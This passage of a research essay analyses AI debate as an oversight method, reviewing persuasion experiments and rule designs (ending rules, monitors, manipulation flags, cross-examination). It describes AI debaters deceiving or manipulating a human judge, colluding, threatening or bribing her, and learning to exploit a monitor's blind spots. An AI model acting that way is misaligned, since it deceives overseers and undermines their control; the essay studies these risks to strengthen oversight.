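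One finding closer to the judge's task is that participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. But nobody asked these participants to verify a particular claim, and a typical AI conversation contained around 37 claims, so a judge who concentrates on one statement should do better.

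Wireheading is also more extreme than persuasion by a flood of facts. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion, which offers reasons and leaves people free to weigh them, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, on questions about public policy, finance and health. The model behaved manipulatively when they prompted it to, and conversations with it changed participants' beliefs and behaviour. The effects differed between topics and countries, so results about political opinions may be a poor guide to how a judge handles a proof.

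Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. Scanning transcripts for such cues may therefore not protect the judge, because a model might still manipulate her while using few of them.

### Questions with a right answer

Experiments with factual questions come closer to what the judge does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In three of the four experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be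 correct.

In one experiment with 420 participants, the last conversation was about the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI always argued for the wrong answer, and it talked participants out of the right one in 42% of these conversations. Other participants saw only a one-line hint stating the wrong answer, and 17% of them switched, so the conversation itself made a large difference.

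Some participants learned after every question whether they had been right. If the AI had misled them four times, it misled them on the fifth question only 21% of the time. Without this feedback, an AI that had been wrong on all four earlier questions still misled participants 48% of the time. Like the participants without feedback, the judge in ideal debate isn't told which earlier statements were true, and she can find out only by checking them herself.

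These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful judge. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard, and in a preliminary test participants got only 47% of them right. A strong hunch can make someone 95% confident about a physics puzzle. Under the rules of ideal debate, the judge must reject anything she has only a hunch about. But participants in the experiment had to choose one of the two answers and could not say that they had failed to verify either.

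People who had money at stake resisted somewhat better. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers in a ten-question quiz, and paid human persuaders for steering them towards an assigned answer. Participants who worked alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points when a human argued for the wrong answer, and by 15.1 points when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it only 46% of the time.

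Liu and colleagues also have evidence against the toy calculation's assumption of a constant chance. Claude's success rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. After participants had seen through one deception, they followed Claude less often overall, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. A first agent that tried to manipulate the judge in every message would risk raising suspicion in the same way, and might do better to behave well for a long time and try once.

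In Jones and colleagues' experiments, longer conversations were no more persuasive than shorter ones, and in one experiment they were slightly less persuasive. This is also weak evidence against the idea that every extra message adds to the danger. The conversations averaged about six messages, and participants could end them early, so those who disagreed with the AI may have kept arguing for longer. Neither study included anything like 500 messages that the reader cannot stop.

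Certainty seems to protect people somewhat. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, they estimated that the AI would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer held with 50% confidence, and 60% out of one held with 90% confidence. But 60% is still a terrible failure rate for a judge.

One question produced the result that best fits Harth's reassuring intuition. If a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, on which day was it half as big as on day 10? The answer is day 9, which anyone can check in one step, much like the final statement in a good debate. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations, far more often than on the other questions. Some false statements are apparently hard to defend to someone who can check them. But conceding is also a failure to follow instructions, and later models may not fail in this way. GPT-5, which the researchers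 used in their last experiment, did not concede once in 702 conversations, though they had removed the sourdough question by then.

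## Who may end the game

In ideal debate, only the first agent can end the game, and the judge has to wait until it does. A designer could instead let the judge or the second agent end the game, or have it end by a counter or at random. Each rule must also specify who wins when the game stops, which matters at least as much as who stops it.

### The ending rule in a formal model

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) describe debate as a zero-sum game whose rules a designer can change one at a time. Two debaters who know everything about the world each propose an answer to a question, then take turns making arguments. When the dialogue ends, the judge can check one fact, and each debater receives a payoff between −1 and 1. The design is good if optimal play produces answers close to the truth.

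A termination condition T is a set of dialogues, and the debate stops as soon as the dialogue so far belongs to T. In the model, only dialogues in T have payoffs, which determine who has won. An ending rule therefore consists of T and the payoffs.

This model represents the judge's habits and limits as a parameter J and does not count her as a player. J can affect T, so the same written rules can produce different games under different judges. A program can end a debate after N rounds, but Kovařík and Carey note that ending it once the debaters stop saying anything relevant requires a judge.

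Ideal debate fits this description if we add a move called "stop".

| Who or what ends the game | A dialogue is in T if |
|---|---|
| The first agent (ideal debate) | the first agent has just played "stop" |
| A limit of k explanations | it contains k explanations and the second agent has pointed at a statement in the last one |
| Chance | the second agent has just pointed and a random draw says "stop" |
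| The second agent | the second agent has just played "stop" |
| The judge | judge J, having read this far, says "stop" |

A designer can combine these rules, for example by setting a limit and letting the first agent end the game before it is reached. Unless a rule also changes the payoffs, the judge decides the winner as she does in ideal debate.

### The price of a fixed limit

With a limit of k explanations, the first agent can use only debate trees of depth k or less. Harth's proof works through one depth at a time, so it shows exactly how the limit affects an honest first agent, which can still win with the answers in D(k) but loses with all others.

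In the earlier example, if the limit is 1, the first agent's best plan is to give explanation A, and the agent loses at a statement of difficulty 1.8. If the limit is 2, the agent can win by giving B and explaining B's hard statement. The limit therefore also affects which explanation the agent should choose. The claim that there are infinitely many primes is in D(3) and needs a limit of 3.

A rule that demanded exactly k explanations would be no harder for the first agent to follow. If the agent reaches a statement s that the judge can already verify, the agent can "explain" s by repeating it and adding that s implies s, until it has given k explanations.

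How much a limit on rounds restricts debate depends on how deep good arguments are. Irving and colleagues point out that repeated halving, as in the prime-counting game, can often turn a long chain of steps into a shallow tree. Twenty explanations are enough for a chain of a million steps if the agent can state each halfway result briefly. But the depth still grows with the question, and even a claim about the average of a large data set needs a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of its size. Their PSPACE result also lets the number of rounds grow with the question, whereas a fixed number n gives the class ΣₙP.

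Kovařík and Carey show that being one round short can ruin a debate. In their toy game, feature debate, the world is a long list of numbers called features. Each debater truthfully reveals one feature per round, and the judge has patience for N rounds. If the question depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal them all, and the debate gets the right answer. If it depends on N + 1, the error can be as large as possible. Suppose each feature can be any number from 0 to 1, the answer is "yes" only if N + 1 particular features all equal 1, and they all do. The honest debater reveals N of them, and the liar avoids revealing the last. The judge considers it practically impossible that this one is also exactly 1, so she answers "no".

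The first agent in ideal debate can make a broad claim and defend only the part that the second agent disputes, so it may need far fewer explanations than there are relevant facts. But the cutoff is still abrupt, because an answer that needs k + 1 explanations loses completely under a limit of k.

A limit can also reward stalling. In some feature debates, a liar can reveal what looks like a serious problem, which the honest debater needs several rounds to explain away. If the judge stops the debate before then, the liar wins. Ideal debate is less vulnerable to this because of its payoffs. If the first agent wastes explanations, it reaches the limit with a statement the judge cannot verify, and loses. The second agent can waste explanations only by pointing at true statements that take many steps to explain, which D(k) already accounts for.

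A known last turn also does less harm in ideal debate than in stock debate. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters can make much bolder claims when the opponent will have no chance to react. In ideal debate, the second agent can still point at any statement in the last explanation, and the judge has to verify that statement.

An honest first agent loses if its answer needs more explanations than the limit allows, and the result looks the same as a liar's defeat. Irving and colleagues want agents to be able to admit ignorance and defend the admission. For example, Alice might claim that nobody can settle a certain question about a game within 100 moves. She plays to delay while Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her, and otherwise she was right. Ideal debate can't run this test, because Bob, as the second agent, would have to present a winning line, and the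 second agent can only point.

Kovařík and Carey also describe a way to shorten some debates without changing the outcome. It applies when the debaters present independent pieces of evidence for "yes" and "no", strongest first, so that no later argument can move the judge more than the same debater's latest one. If the losing debater's latest argument moved the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds she gives an answer) by 0.5, six more can move them by at most 3. If she is already more than about 95% confident in the other answer, those six can't change the outcome and the debate can stop. Ideal debate has no close counterpart, because one false statement can refute an explanation however strong the rest of it looks.

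### A random stop

Suppose instead that a random draw ends the game with probability p each time the second agent has pointed, though the first agent may still end it too. The judge then tries to verify the statement the second agent has just pointed at, so an honest first agent can lose because the draw came too soon. If its answer needs m explanations, the second agent can keep pointing at statements that are too hard for the judge to verify until the last explanation, and the first agent wins with probability (1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹.

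A random stop also makes it risky to keep trying to manipulate the judge. The table uses the earlier made-up case in which each message has a 0.5% chance of deluding her and the first agent stops as soon as one works.

| Ending rule | Honest agent wins if it needs 2 explanations | Honest agent wins if it needs 10 explanations | Manipulation succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent decides | 100% | 100% | Almost certainly, in the long run |
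| Limit of 10 explanations | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Random stop, p = 10% | 90% | 39% | 5% |
| Random stop, p = 1% | 99% | 91% | 33% |

The limit of 10 gives the same protection as a 10% random stop and hurts an honest agent less, unless its answer needs more than ten explanations. Such an answer still has some chance of winning with a random stop.

Random stops make more sense in stock debate, where the danger is that a debater knows it has the last word. If no turn is certain to be the last, a debater always has to expect a reply. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes a prompt telling debaters to leave out a concluding paragraph because more rounds will follow. This may have a similar effect, although its purpose seems to be to save words.

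### Letting the second agent stop

In standard debate, an agent can resign, and its opponent wins. The second agent could save time by resigning when the first agent's case is unbeatable. But if it were weak or didn't want to win, it could also resign against a false answer, which would then win without the judge verifying anything. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which tests debate among other oversight games, warns that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge.

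Letting the second agent demand an immediate verdict would do far more harm. After the first explanation, it would point to any statement too hard for the judge and stop the game. The first agent could then win only if that explanation consisted entirely of statements the judge could verify, which leaves just D(1). In the example with A and B, the second agent would stop B at the statement of difficulty 2.5, before the first agent could explain it.

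The rules could instead let the second agent end the game by raising an alarm that the first agent is manipulating the judge. If the alarm always won, the second agent would raise it in every game, so someone has to check whether it is justified. Even with a checker, a second agent that expects to lose would always raise the alarm, because having it rejected is no worse than an ordinary defeat. If the checker wrongly upholds 5% of false alarms, honest first agents lose at least 5% of their games.

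Different payoffs could discourage the second agent from raising false alarms when it is losing. Suppose it gets 0.5 for an ordinary win or an upheld alarm, −0.5 for an ordinary defeat and −1 for a rejected alarm. When it is certain to lose, a false alarm improves its expected payoff only if the checker would uphold it more than a third of the time. But the game is zero-sum, so the first agent gets 1 from every rejected alarm, which gives it a reason to look suspicious while doing nothing wrong.

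### A judge who can declare a winner early

Harth's first remedy is to let the judge declare a winner before the first agent ends the game. He does not say whether she could declare for either side or only one, and the two versions have very different effects.

If the judge can declare either side the winner, she can give the first agent the victory without verifying anything. That agent then only has to convince her at some point in the debate, rather than reach a statement she can check. Kovařík and Carey mention that debaters might try to bribe or threaten the judge, which can work even if they couldn't follow through, as long as she believes them. A judge who can award victory on the spot is more vulnerable to this.

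The judge can also go wrong without being manipulated. Kovařík and Carey construct questions on which a perfectly rational judge is confident throughout but changes sides every round. For example, suppose nine switches each have a 1% chance of being on, and the question is whether an odd number are on. All nine are on. Before the debate, the judge is 92% sure that the number is even, because probably none are on. After a debater shows her one that is on, she is 93% sure that the number is odd. After a second, she is 93% sure that it is even, and she keeps switching until all nine have been shown. If she ends the debate once she feels sure, her verdict depends on when she stops.

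Stock debate avoids this by continuing however confident the judge is. Irving and colleagues also suggest asking for her opinion after different statements to see whether it settles. If her opinion still changes with every new statement near the end, the debate isn't working.

Suppose the judge can stop at any time, but an early stop always counts as a win for the second agent. This gives the first agent no new way to win. If the judge would have read the same messages anyway, false answers that used to lose still lose, and some that used to win may now lose, so soundness can improve but cannot get worse.

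This rule can penalize honest agents. If the judge wrongly becomes suspicious after 2% of explanations, an honest agent that needs two explanations avoids suspicion 96% of the time, and one that needs ten avoids it 82% of the time. The agent choosing which statements must be explained (the second agent) therefore has a reason to pick ones whose explanations will look strange. The agent giving the explanations (the first agent) has a reason to prefer a short, reassuring argument over a longer one that would end at an easier statement.

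Experimenters already use defaults that put the burden of proof on one side, but not to decide debates that stop early. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one judge prompt for mathematical problems makes Alice lose if her solution relies on an advanced result without a complete proof. Her opponent, Bob, wins whenever her answer is incorrect, even though he does not appear in the transcript.

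A milder version would let the judge stop the game and try to verify the current statement, and the first agent would win if she succeeded. In Harth's model this adds little, because the first agent knows how difficult every statement is for her and would have stopped there itself. But a real agent may underestimate her and keep explaining something she could already check.

### An experiment with the judge in control

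*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which the judge decided when to end the debate. The debates were about difficult reading comprehension questions on science fiction stories, and each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only what they wrote and quoted. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges.

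The judge began by stating how likely she thought each answer was. The two debaters, each assigned one answer, wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. Then the judge and the debaters took turns. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations from the story. On each of her turns, the judge could ask questions, updated her probabilities, and decided whether to continue. Debaters could see her probabilities, so they knew how well their arguments were working, but they could not end the debate when it was going well for them.

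The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gave the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who gave both answers 50% and stopped at once would score −1. If she continued twice and finished with 80% on the correct answer, she would score −0.42, but with 80% on the wrong answer she would score −2.42. Participants competed on a leaderboard for the best average score, and judges received the same hourly pay whatever they scored.

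The 0.05 penalty was meant to stop the judge from prolonging the debate until the debaters had revealed the whole story. She was supposed to continue only while another round seemed likely to teach her enough to outweigh it. For example, if she was 90% confident, a round that could raise her confidence to 92% was worth the penalty.

Debaters' scores depended only on the final probability of their own answer. Michael and colleagues did not penalize length, so that a debater who expected to lose would have no reason to lose faster, perhaps by making worse arguments. The judge's limited patience already gave both debaters a reason to be concise.

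The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. In both, the judge decided when to stop. The study also ran both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
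| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Human debates were 68% as long as human consultancies and led to more accurate verdicts. The difference in accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.04) and remained so when the researchers adjusted for differences between judges. They found no significant difference with GPT-4. In every condition except human debate, the average judge would have scored better by giving each answer a 50% probability and stopping immediately.

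The judge controlled the ending in both debate and consultancy, so comparing them measures the value of an opponent but not the value of letting the judge end the game. The evidence about that rule is more informal and comes from a pilot in which the debaters took turns until they both agreed to stop, and the judge could not interact with them. These debates often ended too early because honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been. At other times, debaters weren't sure whether they had answered a point and kept returning to the same arguments.

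Other researchers had earlier tested debates of one or two turns on questions from the same collection and found no significant benefit. Michael and colleagues think their open-ended format may have helped, since a debater who lies always risks another round in which the opponent can expose the lie. But the number of turns may not explain the difference, because their judges could also ask questions and had no access to the story, while the earlier judges could skim it.

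Letting the judge end the debate had its own problems. Of the roughly 24 human debates that judges got wrong, 25% ended after a single round. Another 8% ended right after the judge changed her mind, before anyone could challenge her new reasoning. Stopping early may not have caused these mistakes, since judges may also have stopped early in many debates they got right. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round after the first one and after any change of mind. In Kovařík and Carey's terms, this would remove from T the dialogues where the judge is most likely to stop too soon.

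Judges were also overconfident. When they gave one answer a probability of at least 95% at the end of a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time. The harder test in ideal debate should prevent some of these mistakes, because the judge has to verify a statement and not just feel confident in an answer. Michael and colleagues mention a similar standard as a fallback, under which a side wins only if it has positively proved its case. They note the drawback that the judge can then no longer treat an opponent's failure to refute an argument as evidence for it.

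### A monitor in the judge's place

A judge can stop a debate early only if she reads it while it is running. In ideal debate, she could wait until the end and read just the final statement and the definitions it depends on. If a debate has ten explanations of five statements each, a judge who wants the option to stop has to read all fifty statements. If a single message can delude her without her noticing, the right to stop only exposes her to more messages.

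A separate monitor, human or machine, could instead read every explanation and stop the game if alarmed, in which case the first agent would lose. If the game ended normally, the judge would see only the small part of the transcript she needed. Fooling the monitor would only keep the game going, so to win by manipulation, the first agent would also have to fool the judge with that small part.

In the made-up example, even a poor monitor helps a judge who still reads the messages. If it catches one in ten manipulative messages before she sees them, the first agent's eventual chance of success falls from near certainty to about 4%. A random stop with p = 10% lowers that chance almost as much, but it ends honest debates just as often. A monitor is better than a random stop only if it stops manipulative debates more often than honest ones.

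The 4% figure depends on the monitor having an independent chance of catching each message. A real monitor may miss one kind of manipulation every time, and training would reward the first agent for finding it. Kovařík and Carey consider a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but note that this might be even harder to judge than the original question.

A machine monitor could be similar to the model that Irving and colleagues propose, which would learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most debates without her. The model could be less capable than the debaters if judging is easier than debating, as they assume. But a model that imitates human verdicts may also imitate human mistakes. Michael and colleagues, who also propose training an AI judge, want people to keep correcting it as the debaters improve so that the debaters don't learn to exploit its errors.

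If the monitor stops a game, that also has to count as a defeat for the first agent. Kovařík and Carey allow for a judge who ignores suspicious debates, and a monitor could likewise cancel a game and give both sides a payoff of 0. But a first agent that expected to lose would prefer 0 to −1, so it would have a reason to make the debate look suspicious.

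## What the second agent may say

The second agent in ideal debate can point at a statement, but it cannot tell the judge that the statement is there only to manipulate her. In stock debate, as Irving and colleagues designed it, the second agent could say so. Harth suspects that a usable version of ideal debate would have to restore some of this ability, probably by letting the second agent claim that wireheading is occurring.

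The second agent may be as good at manipulation as the first, so it is hard to decide how much of its speech to restore. The smallest addition is a flag that means only "manipulation". Cross-examination goes further by letting the second agent question the first, and full speech removes the restriction.

### A flag that means "manipulation"

Harth does not say how such a claim would work in play. The flag has to come before the judge reads the message, since a judge who has read it may already be deluded. Each explanation would therefore go first to the second agent, which would either point at a statement as usual or raise the flag. The delay does no harm in ideal debate, because the judge decides only at the end.

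Once a debater flags a message, the judge can't safely read it to check whether the flag is justified, so she can only guess. Someone in an online discussion of debate pointed out that a debater who is about to lose can always claim that its opponent is hacking the judge's mind and that she must stop reading. One reply proposed that she should stop and that the game should then be decided at random, with the debater who raised the alarm winning 25% of the time.

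In ideal debate this rule fails whatever the percentage. Suppose the second agent wins with probability f whenever it raises the flag. It would otherwise lose both to an honest first agent with a verifiable answer and to a first agent whose message is certain to delude the judge, so it raises the flag against both. Each of them then wins with probability 1 − f, so changing f helps or hurts them equally. With f = 25%, manipulators still win 75% of their games, and honest agents lose 25% of the games they should have won.

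So somebody has to read the flagged message, and it should not be the judge. Separate readers could rule on it with no say in who wins the debate. They would have less to read than a monitor who checks every explanation. The second agent would also show them where to look, and it may be much better than they are at spotting manipulation.

If there are several readers, they should probably vote separately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, groups of human judges were right 65.3% of the time after a debate when the researchers weighted their votes by confidence, up from 45.8% before it. Discussing their verdicts after the debate didn't make people more accurate. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. All these groups were judging scientific and technological facts, and it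 may be harder to agree on what counts as manipulation.

False alarms should also harm an honest first agent as little as possible. For example, an upheld flag could require only that the first agent replace the message. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the readers uphold 5% of false alarms and 90% of justified ones, and that their rulings are independent. If the second agent has one flag and an upheld flag ends the game, an honest first agent loses 5% of its games this way, and a manipulator gets its message through 10% of the time. If the second agent has two flags and the first agent loses only when the readers uphold both, the honest agent's losses fall to 0.25%, but a manipulator can try twice and succeeds 19% of the time.

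The milder rule weakens Harth's guarantee only slightly. An honest first agent can usually reword a message or choose another explanation, so it loses only those answers in D for which every available explanation looks manipulative. But the rule does nothing if the second agent colludes with the first and never raises the flag.

### Judging the accusation

Ordinary readers may not be able to tell whether the flag is justified. To call a message manipulative is to make a claim about how it will affect a particular person, and the most dangerous messages may look innocent. Barnes told Filan, the host of AXRP, that one option would be to debate whether a claim relied on a dubious persuasive strategy.

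In ideal debate, the first agent would then have to explain the statement "my message does not manipulate the judge". But its explanation is another message, which the second agent can also flag. In an ordinary debate, explanations can make progress because a good one breaks a statement into easier ones. There is no reason to expect that here, since the tenth defence of a message may be as hard to assess as the first. A rule could stop the regress, for example by forbidding flags against defences, but the readers would then have to make the last decision without help.

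If the first agent must prove that a flagged message is harmless, an honest first agent needs a winning debate tree and also, for every message the second agent might flag, a proof of harmlessness that ends in statements someone can verify. Such proofs may rarely exist, so this rule could remove most of D. If the second agent must instead prove that the message is harmful, it has to argue its case, so the rules must let it do more than flag.

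The second agent could mark a sentence as irrelevant instead of claiming that it is manipulative. A sentence is irrelevant if the explanation would support its conclusion equally well without it. This narrower charge would be easier to settle, because a reader can test it by deleting the sentence. The rule would catch flattery, threats and stories that serve no logical purpose, but the first agent could still hide manipulation in the wording of a relevant sentence.

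Once the second agent can argue, either agent might try to manipulate the judge. The person who raised the problem in the online discussion pointed out that the accuser could mix its accusation with its own attempt at mind hacking. Asking the accused debater to respond would also be risky for the judge, because the accusation might be true.

The other participant answered that confusing a judge may be harder than exposing someone else's attempt to confuse her. If so, the judge should demand an explanation of what is wrong with the message, not just a warning to stop reading. This assumption resembles the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but it also has to cover messages that work as soon as the judge reads them. Some programs contain a bug that lets an attacker take them over when they read a certain input. If a judge had a weakness like that, no explanation afterwards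 would help her. Neither participant had evidence about whether people have such weaknesses.

Explaining the trick helps against manipulation that works slowly and through apparent reasons. Holding back the message helps against both this and text that works at once. A bare flag also gives the second agent little opportunity to manipulate anyone.

### Cross-examination

The idea of cross-examination comes from experiments at OpenAI in 2019, in which people played the AI agents. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates about problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

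Free-text debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions or pretend not to understand them. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice's density varied. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and added a new question to take control of the conversation.

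To prevent this, the researchers made each round of the debate focus on one disputed claim, much as the second agent does in ideal debate by pointing. But the stricter format gave debaters only 250 characters for an argument, which was often too few to refer precisely to concepts the judge didn't know. When an opponent challenged a claim, the dishonest debater could say the claim had meant whatever was most convenient.

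For example, suppose the first agent claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when in fact there are four. It explains:

- There are three primes between 0 and 5.
- There are two primes between 5 and 10.
- These two statements imply that there are five primes between 0 and 10.

If the second agent points at the first statement, the first agent lists 2, 3 and 5. If it points at the next one, the first agent lists 5 and 7. Each answer is fine as long as nobody asks for the other, and the second agent can point only once.

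Under cross-examination, the second agent can question a copy of the first agent, saved right after it wrote the explanation. The copy doesn't know which statement the second agent will dispute, so it can't adapt its answer to the challenge. If the second agent asks whether the number 5 belongs to the lower range, the upper range or both, the copy has to commit to an answer. If it says the lower range, the upper range has only one prime. If it says the upper range, the lower range has only two. If it says both, the third statement is false because it counts 5 twice. The second agent then points out the false statement to the judge. If a copy gave different answers to the same question, the second agent could show the judge the contradiction.

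In the rules that Barnes and colleagues describe, questions and answers can each be up to 200 characters long. They take place outside the main debate, so they use the judge's time only if a debater quotes them. Barnes told Filan that questioning saved copies was one of the changes that made debate feel much more promising to her. Human debaters can only approximate it, for example by playing in teams of two whose members can't communicate. In theory, it also extends the problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP.

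Harth thinks cross-examination has a place in ideal debate. In a reply to a reader, he explained that it would let the first agent leave a concept undefined until the argument depended on it, because the agent would have to describe the concept the same way every time. His theorem already assumes this consistency, so adding cross-examination does not shrink D.

With weaker agents, the rule can hurt honest debaters, because Barnes and colleagues let the questioner ask about ten times and choose which answer to show. Suppose an honest agent's copy gives a careless answer 3% of the time, and a liar's copy contradicts itself 20% of the time. Over ten attempts, the honest agent's copy has a 26% chance of giving at least one careless answer, and the liar's copy has an 89% chance of contradicting itself at least once. The rule still favours honesty in this example, but the judge needs to know how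 many answers the questioner left out.

Cross-examination also gives the second agent 200 characters at a time to influence the judge. A designer could reduce this by allowing only a standard question, such as "What does this word mean in this statement?", with the second agent filling in the word and the statement. That would be enough to expose the trick with "between", but it would do little about wireheading, because a manipulative message can be unambiguous and the copy's answer is more text from the first agent.

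### Taking turns as explainer

Barnes and colleagues also noticed that the debater who chose how to break down a problem had an advantage. A dishonest debater could divide it misleadingly and then make claims that were each true. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack this argument than when it presented its own. The researchers therefore had both debaters present arguments at the same time and then attack each other's. In ideal debate, a dishonest first agent always chooses the breakdown.

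A commenter on Harth's post worried that ideal debate needs a judge who insists that a statement is completely true, which seems hard outside formal mathematics. The commenter suggested letting the agents take turns as explainer. Each agent would explain its own answer while the other points, and if the judge accepts both final statements, the agent with the shorter path would win.

This would help with the puzzle about heaps of sand. The false argument, that adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, needs an explanation. The honest agent can state that a million grains are a heap, which most judges will accept immediately. That path has length zero, so the honest agent wins even if the judge also accepts the false argument.

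But short arguments can also be wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it. The contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three, but explaining why takes longer than giving the false argument, which many people accept, that two doors are left and so each has a 50% chance. An honest first agent could win ideal debate by going through the cases. If the agents took turns, the honest agent could lose to a shorter false argument that the judge also accepted.

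Taking turns therefore gives the true answer another chance to win when the judge makes mistakes, but it can also make an honest agent lose a game it would otherwise have won. The rule must also cover the case where the judge accepts neither argument. And each agent would still be explaining its own answer, so neither could warn the judge about the other's messages.

### The cost of full speech

The rules could let the second agent speak freely without making the judge go back to comparing the two agents, as she does in stock debate. They could still require the first agent to get her to verify the final statement, after letting the second agent comment on it. This would help with statements that only look obvious, because the second agent could explain what is wrong with them.

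Letting the second agent talk would also change which statements the judge can verify. In Harth's model, the difficulty of a statement is fixed for a given judge, but with an opponent who talks, it depends on what the opponent says. An honest first agent can then count on winning only if it reaches statements that the judge can verify after hearing the most confusing objection available. The judge could probably still verify the line of school arithmetic at the end of the debate about primes. Other true statements might be harder to verify, given how often the AI in Jones and colleagues' experiment talked people out of confident, correct answers. However, nobody in that experiment defended the right answer, whereas an honest first agent would.

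Researchers usually measure the value of a speaking opponent by comparing debate with consultancy. But consultancy is only partly like ideal debate, in which the second agent steers the first by pointing. A consultant has no opponent, so it can avoid the weakest part of its argument unless the judge asks about it. Pointing alone might therefore provide some of debate's advantage over consultancy. None of the experiments below tested an opponent that only points, so they can't show how much of that advantage comes from speech.

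In early experiments, the judge often lacked the relevant evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models argue about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. Debate helped there, as it did in a study of human debaters by Michael and colleagues. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller, and when the judge could see all the material, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the earlier benefit may have come from opponents supplying missing passages rather than from helping the judge check an argument.

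### One critique and a judge who checks it

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges who could see both the problem and the proposed answer. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. In debate, a critic then said whether it agreed and why. The judge, a weaker model, decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids.

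The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore gets a poor score. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict to see how often it had worked through the problem itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself in consultancy | Judge checked for itself in debate |
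|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

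The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. In the three successful pairs, debate helped mainly because judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy. The critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones in these pairs, but no better or barely better in the other two.

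The last two rows raise a worry about adding speech to ideal debate. Its judge is supposed to verify a statement for herself, but these judges did so less often when they had a critic to listen to, and summarised the disagreement instead. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate this habit from general differences in ability, and human judges may behave differently.

The critic needed only one message to produce the benefit. When the researchers removed the later exchange of arguments, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. This suggests a compromise between a flag and full speech, in which the second agent may write one short objection and nothing more. That would limit its chances to manipulate the judge while still letting it say what was wrong.

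But the critic in this experiment was free to agree with the proposer, so the judge learned something from whether it objected. In ideal debate the second agent always tries to make the first lose and would object every time, so the judge could learn only from the content of the objection. Elasky and colleagues also tested how well judges labelled solutions, without training the debaters on the verdicts. A first agent trained against one-message critics might learn to write arguments that take more than one message to refute.

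### Judges with prior beliefs and experts who disagree

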